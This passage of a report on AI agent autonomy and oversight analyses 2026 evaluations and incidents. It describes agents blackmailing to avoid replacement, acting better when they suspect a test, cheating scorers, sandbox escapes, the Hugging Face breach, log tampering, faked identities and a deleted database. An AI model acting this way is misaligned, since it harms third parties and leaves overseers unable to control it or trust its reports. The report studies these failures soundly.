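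Suppose the payments company's agent handles invoices in batches of 100 and gets 99% of invoices right overall. If the errors are random, about 37% of batches are perfect. If they all fall on one unusual type of batch, 99% of batches are perfect and every invoice in the rest is wrong. The second pattern is easier to manage if the clerk can recognise the unusual batches in advance. If she can't, rerunning the agent as a check won't help, because it will probably fail in the same way.

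### Cheating, and a fictional threat

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) concluded that its estimate of the model's horizon depended heavily on how it treated attempts to cheat. OpenAI, which makes the model, reviewed and approved METR's post before publication. A month later, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

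Cheating on a test does little harm by itself, but the agent has scored well by doing something its instructions forbid. An agent working in a company might meet a target in a similar way, with other people's money involved.

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an Anthropic study by Lynch, Wright and colleagues, tested 16 models from several developers in fictional scenarios. In the main version, the researchers gave a model access to a company's email and told it to promote American industrial competitiveness. The model learned from the emails that the company would replace it that afternoon with a system that had a different goal, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In other scenarios, some models leaked secret documents to a competitor or let an executive die by cancelling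 an emergency alert.

When the researchers varied the set-up, they found that either a threat of replacement or a conflict of goals could be enough to produce blackmail, and that the behaviour essentially disappeared when neither was present. Direct instructions not to do such things reduced it but did not stop it. The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test.

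That gap can support opposite conclusions. The high rates may mean little because models are playing along with an obviously contrived story, or the low rates may be misleading because models behave well when they suspect a test. The second problem arose with a later Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its September 2025 system card reported much better behaviour in tests of this kind, but the model also often said that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, misbehaviour became somewhat more common, though generally no worse than in earlier models.

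### Real people on the other end

In July 2026, an AISI test accidentally removed some of the doubt about fictional settings. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated networks it was comparing. It gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

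In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It pressed the project's maintainer to approve the code through false identities it had created. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Agents also sent harmful files to people. One left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents, and some of those agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

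| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These counts give a rate of 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and later agents built on what earlier ones had left. It would be more accurate to say that one model found a bad approach once and several of its runs then followed it.

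The agents had also received poor instructions. OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks they could attack and several systems they couldn't, but it gave no explicit rules about using the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the permitted scope. That explains part of the behaviour, but some agents broke out of their role even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, and AISI hadn't told any of them to deceive anyone. AISI is still unsure when, or whether, the agents understood that the people were real.

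A human maintainer stopped the worst attempt by examining the code and refusing it, despite pressure from several invented colleagues. The maintainer did much better than the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, who approved 86% of dangerous commands, perhaps because a maintainer knows the project and has a reason to protect it. But this is only one case, and AISI describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several of the incidents.

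### The same behaviour in a simulation

AISI then built a simulation that drew on such incidents but contained no live systems. GPT-5.5 never completed an unsanctioned attack on software outside the permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). As in July, the agent invented people to deceive developers, and it posted comments disputing correct security reviews. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a target outside them.

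Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even in runs where it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company could take some comfort from such requests, but only if a person answers them.

If a reviewer does answer, and refuses each dangerous request 13.6% of the time, as Anthropic's testers did, an attack that needs one approval succeeds 86% of the time. An attack that needs ten succeeds only 23% of the time (0.864¹⁰) if the refusals are independent. The same multiplication that makes long tasks likely to fail would then help protect the company. But a reviewer who believes the agent's first false explanation is likely to believe the next nine as well, so the real figure could be as high as 86%.

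OpenAI's own test ranked the models in the opposite order. OpenAI gave them a difficult or impossible task and checked whether they went beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, while Astra did so in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's system card for Astra also reports that it made fewer unauthorised transactions and caused less data loss than GPT-5.6 Sol in realistic office settings.

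Both results can be correct, because the scenarios differ. OpenAI built its test after agents in one of its evaluations broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and it may have trained Astra to avoid that kind of failure without making other kinds less likely. A model that scores zero in 100 independent trials could also still misbehave up to about 3% of the time in that same scenario. OpenAI has an interest in the result too. A buyer who saw only one of these tests would draw the wrong conclusion about which model is safer in general, and it isn't clear that either one is.

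### From a test rate to a real one

Sceptics think that researchers read too much into results like these. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at AISI, compared studies of scheming AI to the research of the 1960s and 1970s that claimed to have taught apes language. In both fields, they argued, enthusiastic researchers relied on striking anecdotes and described their subjects in human terms, often without proper controls. A blackmail test that leaves a model one dramatic option and counts how often the model takes it is open to this criticism. The July incident is less open to it because nobody wrote a story for the agent to complete, but the evidence is still largely one chain of events.

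The rates certainly don't apply to ordinary use. A rough way to see why is to split up the risk:

chance of harm per task = chance that the task tempts the agent × chance that it then breaks its instructions × chance that the safeguards miss it

Most of these tests estimate only how often an agent gives in to temptation, because their designers make the temptation nearly certain and often switch the safeguards off. If one task in 10,000 contains a real temptation, the agent gives in 30% of the time, and safeguards miss 10% of those attempts, the chance of harm is three in a million per task. A company that gives its agent 10,000 tasks a year would expect one harmful event about every 33 years. A developer whose agents handle ten million tasks a day would expect 30 a day. The frequency of temptation and the safeguards' miss rate are guesses, and an error in either affects the estimate as much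 as a proportionally equal error in the rate that the tests measure.

The tests can also understate the danger. AISI says the main limitation of its September result is that a model may notice it is in a simulation and behave differently. AISI also based that test on known incidents, and it says that finding failures no earlier model has shown is an unsolved problem.

### Simulated crises

War games can test language models on decisions that would be too dangerous to give them in a real trial. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put a language model in charge of each of eight fictional countries. Every day for two simulated weeks, each country's model chose from a list of actions ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, and a separate model described the consequences. All five models tested escalated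 in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms. A few runs ended in nuclear attacks, most often with a version of GPT-4 that had received no safety training. One suggested explanation is that models learn from writing on international relations, which is mostly about how conflicts escalate.

Those models are now old, but newer ones haven't been clearly less prone to escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the 21 games. No real people were at risk, however, and a game about nuclear crises encourages nuclear moves.

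Comparing models with people helps show how much of this behavior comes from the game itself. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to more than 100 national security experts and to language models simulating teams of such experts. The experts and models made broadly similar choices, but the models were more aggressive in some respects, and their answers changed with details of the instructions.

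In all three studies the models either gave the orders or stood in for the people who would. None of the studies tested the same model both as commander and as adviser to a human commander, the comparison most needed to judge a proposal to restrict AI to advice. A model that chooses a strike when it is in charge might well recommend one when it isn't, since Karnofsky's tool and agent both start from the same best-scoring action. It might also recommend more or less caution if it expects a person to make the final choice.

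An experiment could separate these possibilities by playing each crisis three times, once with the model giving orders, once with it advising experienced officers, and once with the officers alone. Comparing the model's orders with its recommendations would show whether its role changes what it proposes. The officers' decisions in the advised games would show how many bad recommendations they rejected, and comparing those decisions with the ones they made alone would show whether the advice had made them more aggressive.

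## How much autonomy users and developers grant over time

Researchers set up those tests so that the agents could act. In ordinary work, somebody has to decide to let an agent act, often just by changing a setting. Records of these decisions can show whether people keep a restriction once it gets in their way. The best records come from programming, where agents first came into wide use.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed whole Claude Code sessions and 998,481 single actions from Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. The data came from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic sampled single actions from the API because it couldn't reliably tell which requests belonged to the same job. Claude classified the data because privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting it by hand.

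At that time, Claude Code still used manual approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as growing trust, but adds that some people may just have been configuring the product to their preferences. The heaviest users may also have been readier to trust the agent from the start. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and came out in mid-February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

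Anthropic also measured how long Claude worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the longest one in a thousand runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggested to Anthropic that existing models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. The longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and Anthropic guesses that an influx of new users and the end of the holidays changed the mix of work. The increase is weak evidence for a forecast because it covers only three months and one run in a thousand.

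### Did supervision change form, or weaken?

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Beginners check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic warns regulators against requiring a person to approve every action, a rule that would also be inconvenient for Anthropic because it sells agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats Anthropic's interpretation, but it also cites the company's finding about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, that greater autonomy makes casual oversight harder and gives users reasons to do less of it.

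The rival reading is that supervision weakened, and a rough calculation shows why more interruptions don't rule it out. Suppose each turn contains five requests for approval. A beginner who refuses 3% of requests, the average rate for Claude Code, and interrupts 5% of turns will step in at least once in about 18% of turns:

1 − (0.97⁵ × 0.95) ≈ 0.18

A user who has turned approval off can step in only by interrupting. If she interrupts at the experienced users' rate of 9%, she interrupts nearly twice as often as the beginner but steps in half as often overall. The five requests are invented, and the 9% covers experienced users with and without approval, so the result shows only that interruptions can rise while total interventions fall. One well-timed interruption may also be more useful than several refusals.

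The reasons for interrupting count a little against Anthropic's reading too.

| Why people interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped by itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice of approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to go on alone | 7% | To clarify a vague request | 13% |
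| They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for passwords or access | 12% |
| To change what they had asked for | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Most of the listed interruptions are about getting the work done. Some corrections may have prevented damage, but nobody can tell from these categories how many. Claude's own stops are somewhat reassuring, since it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

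Both readings assume that the beginners' approvals were real checks. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if a person approves as a formality, the agent has more autonomy than its settings indicate. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved an obviously dangerous command. If ordinary beginners are similar, the restriction was already failing as a check before anyone switched it off, and switching it off changed less than the rise from 20% to 40% suggests.

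Better measurements could help decide the matter. For approvals, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* would record how long people take to approve, how often they edit or refuse a proposal, and whether they notice bad proposals planted among the good ones. For supervised autonomy, it would measure how long a person takes to respond to an alarm and then to take competent control. At the payments company, a clerk who approves every transfer within two seconds would fail the approval check, and one who needs an hour to work out what the agent was doing would fail the check for supervised autonomy.

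### The share of actions that nobody can undo

In the API data, about 80% of actions came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. But Anthropic also can't see reviews that customers do later in their own systems.

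The 0.8% is less reassuring than it sounds because it is a share of actions, not jobs. An agent that took 124 steps to read invoices and compare them with orders, then one step to send the money, would also score 0.8%. The sample also gives more weight to jobs with many steps, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where an agent may edit files hundreds of times.

Claude also rated each action's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. Few actions scored high on both. Trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real, and it believes many of the riskiest-looking actions were security tests.

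People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of actions on the most complex. That fits the complaint that nobody can approve every step of a long job. It also means that people were least involved in the jobs that are hardest to follow afterwards.

### What people still decide

An approval setting reveals little about who makes the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it counted as finished, while Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

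Here too, people who knew more delegated more. Each instruction set off about five actions in a typical novice session and about twelve in a typical expert session. Novice sessions ended in success backed by solid evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. So some of the autonomy people grant is probably well judged, because they know what to ask for and can recognise a bad result. However, the study measures expertise in the task, not skill in catching dangerous commands.

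Over the same months, fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while operating software, which includes deploying it and running live systems, rose from 14% to 21%. A mistake in a live system can affect customers at once, whereas one in a draft program usually has no effect until somebody runs it. The same approval setting therefore covered more consequential tasks in April than in October.

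### When the default changed

By June 2026 many users had loosened Claude Code's restrictions themselves. Anthropic reported in its August announcement that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting certain commands run without approval, and that the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

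(The refusal rate may have been falling as well. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, a security newsletter's article on the same subject, gives an approval rate of 93%, against the 97% that Anthropic published in August. Those figures may not count the same requests.)

Anthropic introduced its automated check, in which a second AI system reviews the agent's actions, in March 2026. At first it was an option on Team plans that required an administrator's approval, and human approval of every file change and command was still the default, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). On 14 August the automated check became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans. Large organisations could wait so that administrators could evaluate it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge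 of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026). On 22 October Anthropic announced that the same default would reach most of its other Claude apps the following week. Its settings guide, *Choose a permission mode*, now lists the automated check as the starting mode in recent versions of Claude Code for the terminal and for a widely used code editor, though users can still choose manual approval.

Per-action approval went from the default to an option in about seven months. Whether that loosened the safeguard depends on what a user was doing before. Users who read each request lost a human check unless they switched back. Those who had bypassed all checks gained an automated one if they accepted the new mode, which also sets aside the broadest rules users had written. Anthropic's case for the change relies heavily on the users who had bypassed the checks. But new users used to start by approving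 actions and could later loosen that requirement, whereas now they have to find the setting that turns approval on.

Less evidence supports the October extension. Anthropic says it used its tests to improve the check across its products, but the safety figures it published apply only to Claude Code. Anthropic had warned in its February study that programming is unusually easy to supervise, because people can run the code and compare the results before releasing it. Outside programming, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, and a test suite can't catch mistakes such as emailing the wrong person.

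OpenAI had made a similar but more limited change in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a mode for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in which a separate agent makes the decisions that users would otherwise make. Sessions in this mode stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. OpenAI offered it alongside a default mode that still asked a person for approval and a third mode that removed these interruptions at the expense of oversight.

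Users were starting to give agents more autonomy before companies offered them a product for it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who had begun building a system that automatically approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. He dropped the project when Anthropic released its own version. He now runs three or four sessions at once, and he once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

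The same engineer goes back to manual review when Claude comments on a colleague's code. A manager at the health company Garner set the system not to approve messages to other people, and an engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks every action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Anthropic picked these customers for a promotional article, so they may be more careful than most. Still, they show that people can stop approving every action and keep restrictions where an error would be serious.

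### AI that leads AI research

AI developers also decide how much autonomy to give AI over their own research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype index of how much of its AI R&D Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels, which come from a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI. Anthropic's published shares for August imply this division, with the first two rows worked out by subtraction:

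| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing, or less than collaborating | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | Over 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level instruction, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | Finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys the solution with no person involved | None measured |

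In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work. "Leads" here means something close to supervised autonomy, not that Claude sets the research programme or builds its successor alone. How safe this is depends on the supervision.

Software does most of the monitoring because agents make too many decisions for people to watch. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any moment on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A second system later reads records of the agents' work and flags roughly 100,000 a week for another automated review. About 50 a week go to a person. Researchers also see what their own agents produce, so people look at more than these 50 cases.

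The same pressure now applies to reviewing finished work. Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's code, and human review of that code has become the slowest step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. As in Gwern's argument from Amdahl's law, each improvement in Claude makes it more tempting to let Claude review the code too.

Anthropic calculated the 26% figure itself from internal messages and documents, with Claude's help. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work carries its own risk. A rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is probably too large to be only a classification error, but the exact number deserves little weight.

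Outsiders have had trouble checking claims of this kind. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey about AI's help with research provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also objected that the report did not account for how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. By that argument, the empty last row of the table offers little reassurance.

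METR later got much closer access. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. According to a summary by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the increase. If that is right, a developer that went back to human-led research would give up a good deal of speed, a bigger sacrifice than most other restrictions on AI would require.

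OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction and with people still setting the research priorities. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements and is hard to reconcile with its *Research acceleration* update, in which agents still could not complete most tasks of four to eight hours by themselves. A system that often needs help can still meet the definition, because the definition includes human direction, but the word "intern" may lead readers to expect something more dependable.

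### What the extra autonomy is worth

According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with the automated check than it did under the old default. The gain in output is much smaller. Among companies on Team and Enterprise plans, users of the automated check submit about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes that programmers propose to colleagues). That figure is Anthropic's own, and people who adopt a new mode early may be more productive anyway.

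If the 25% increase is accurate and came only from time saved, approvals had been taking up about a fifth of working time (1 − 1/1.25). That is a large share, but removing it gains far less than the tenfold increase in the example of the clerk who spent nine minutes checking one minute's work. A pull request also still has to pass review, be worth having, and earn or save somebody money.

*The state of AI in 2026*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey, found that the share of firms with revenue above $1 billion that were scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax was roughly flat, at 37%. The survey covers AI in general, not only agents, and the earnings figure doesn't capture larger gains at firms that already reported an effect. It may also be too early to see the full benefit, since factories took decades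 to profit fully from electricity. But the survey gives no sign that firms without agents are already falling behind on profit.

A restriction can weaken even without competition if the people who have to apply it find it tedious. In the two-firm game, a manager stops requiring approval because a rival would otherwise take her customers. Claude Code's users stopped requiring it when the profit was unproven, and often without anyone asking them to. A programmer who clicks "approve" a hundred times a day has her own reason to turn the requests off, though competition may add to it later.

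### How much autonomy workers want AI to have

Programmers who choose to use an agent are a poor guide to what other workers want. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao and colleagues at Stanford University surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about tasks from their own jobs. Workers favoured having AI automate 46% of the tasks, even after considering that they might lose their jobs or enjoy their work less. When asked how much human involvement they wanted, on a scale from none to constant, workers in 45% of occupations most often chose the middle, an equal partnership with the AI.

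An equal partnership gives the AI more than an advisory role but much less than full autonomy. If workers decided, many jobs would stop around the "collaborates" level. But their employers may choose differently, and software companies choose the default settings. Workers' views could also change with practice. They answered in early 2025, when few of them could have used an agent for long, and experienced Claude Code users turned approval off most often.

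## Incidents in which AI agents exceeded their authority

People gave agents most of their current freedom by changing a setting or a default. But agents have also done things their instructions prohibited, sometimes to the systems of people who had nothing to do with the task.

### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a network for software founders, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, whose customers create programs by describing what they want. The agent could write code, run it and change the application's live database. Lemkin had told it to make no more changes without his permission. It deleted the database anyway, erasing records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him the data was unrecoverable, but he restored it himself.

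Lemkin published the agent's messages, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and apologised. Most of the public record comes from those two accounts. Lemkin had banned changes only by telling the agent so in a chat, and the agent still had permission to delete records. Masad promised to separate live databases from test ones automatically, which would have protected the database even with the agent acting freely. He also promised an optional advisory mode, in which the agent could only plan and discuss.

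### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and bring back a short code, called a flag, as proof. The instructions ruled out every other route. To see the most the models could do, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The incident that followed involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

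Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without a direct internet connection, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. The agents could install software through a shared internal service.

Some of the tasks probably have no solution. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of them, and that 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other came from that group. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that the software service let them leave notes for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reports that about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. When agents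 had nearly used up their budgets, others recruited them for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks.

The agents also reached the internet through the software service. They found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and used these along with security flaws to get further into the company's systems. About 700 agents joined the attack. They went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

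METR concluded in August that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they held back because they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. MINT Lab's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that when METR's software labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined in the peak hour, 97 were after the scorer's code or information about it. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets, which Hugging Face's own investigators also believed.

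No such scorer existed, and OpenAI hadn't set up the test to check how an agent got its flag, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first night for full marks. OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day as METR's, still describes the agents as looking for solutions online. If METR is right, securing the answers better wouldn't have removed the reason for the attack.

Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, and many joined because it would help the others. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. A LessWrong discussion under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes one agent that called the plan malicious and stayed out. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about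 7% succeeded, though the alterations METR found were only small tests. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people, but a supervisor who relies on the same record would also be fooled.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to hacking tests. The harm was modest for so much access, probably in part because of what the agents happened to be looking for.

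### What OpenAI's staff saw beforehand

People at OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and using the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to agents in this same test, which were using the software service as a message board, and decided they didn't need to stop the run. On 5 July, after heavy use by agents had crashed the service, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, and the new message board appeared the next day.

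This was supervised autonomy, and it failed because the people who looked at the evidence didn't understand it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents hadn't grasped the importance of the message board.

Hugging Face cut the attackers off on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later without naming OpenAI. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached its data. A new alarm on 19 July prompted the investigation that revealed the attack had come from OpenAI. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights how OpenAI found out. Its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and were told that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack.

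The breach is by far the best documented of these cases, with findings published by three organisations, but the outside investigation had limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI confined METR and Redwood to a short period in July. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without a note saying so. METR took no payment. Because the records were so long, METR left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR says it can't rule out that those agents misled it.

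### Other tests that reached real targets

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, in some cases as far back as April. The company had misconfigured the tests. Anadolu Agency reported that a harmful software package released by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic both ran the tests and established what had happened.

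Meta has said that its AI got into places it shouldn't have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). In *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, Cross (2026) counts five cases from July and August in disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Cross also includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet.

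In a case from October 2026, the research company Trajectory Labs tested what AI agents do when a task has no solution. It asked them for the official answers to nonexistent problems, supposedly from Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. The agents had internet access and instructions never to stop or give up. Nobody had told them to hack anything or impersonate anyone.

On 20 October about 40 of the agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrator passwords and the benchmark's private records. Some posed as Epoch AI staff. Epoch AI noticed and set up a decoy for them to query and a hotline for writing to its employees. In three hours the agents sent the decoy 36,411 requests and left 487 messages on the hotline. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised it as a copy and returned to the real one.

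AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian account that draws on the security news site BleepingComputer, takes these details from what the two organisations published. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this. "Never give up" is an extreme instruction, but a manager gives a similar one by telling the payments agent not to come back until a supplier's account balances.

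### Incidents that began with looking something up

In mid-June 2026, some OpenAI agents that were allowed to read web pages but not write to them found a way to use their read access to write to an obscure German wiki. There they asked each other for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes how outside researchers pieced this together, and OpenAI later acknowledged it. The main damage was probably to the test the agents were taking, since they used the wiki to cheat. But the case is also relevant to any company that gives its assistant read-only access on the theory that reading is harmless.

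The OpenAI agent in the June incident was researching medical spending, a task that sounds even safer. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems* (2026) reports that the agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and wrote files to an internal government server. By late September Australia was conducting its own forensic investigation, which would provide a source other than OpenAI.

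Other OpenAI agents went beyond their instructions that summer while gathering information on United States government websites. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI disclosed this in September, around the time the company paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press described the agents as "probing" the sites, which doesn't necessarily mean they gained access.

Also in September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run got out of its sandbox and consulted an outside chatbot. California sued OpenAI in November and alleges that the company detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has ruled on that claim.

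The Hugging Face attack has similar origins. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files it couldn't open, and it tried to force its way to the internet through the software service. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file about proteins and left the first note asking whether anyone had it. Neither agent had been given a hacking task. Calling a task research gave no protection, because the agents could still act while doing it, and they acted most aggressively when they couldn't get the information they needed.

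### Harm from advice that a person followed

An AI that can only give advice can still contribute to serious harm. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride, a component of table salt, from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT about what could replace it, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, developed hallucinations, and stayed for three weeks.

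The doctors never saw his conversation, so they couldn't tell exactly what ChatGPT had told him. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, it mentioned bromide, gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. Bromide is a sensible substitute for some purposes other than eating. The man made the decision and carried it out himself, and he had about ninety days in which to stop. Like the clerk when everything she knows about a supplier comes from the AI, he had no second source of information.

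### Which of these would an advice-only rule have prevented?

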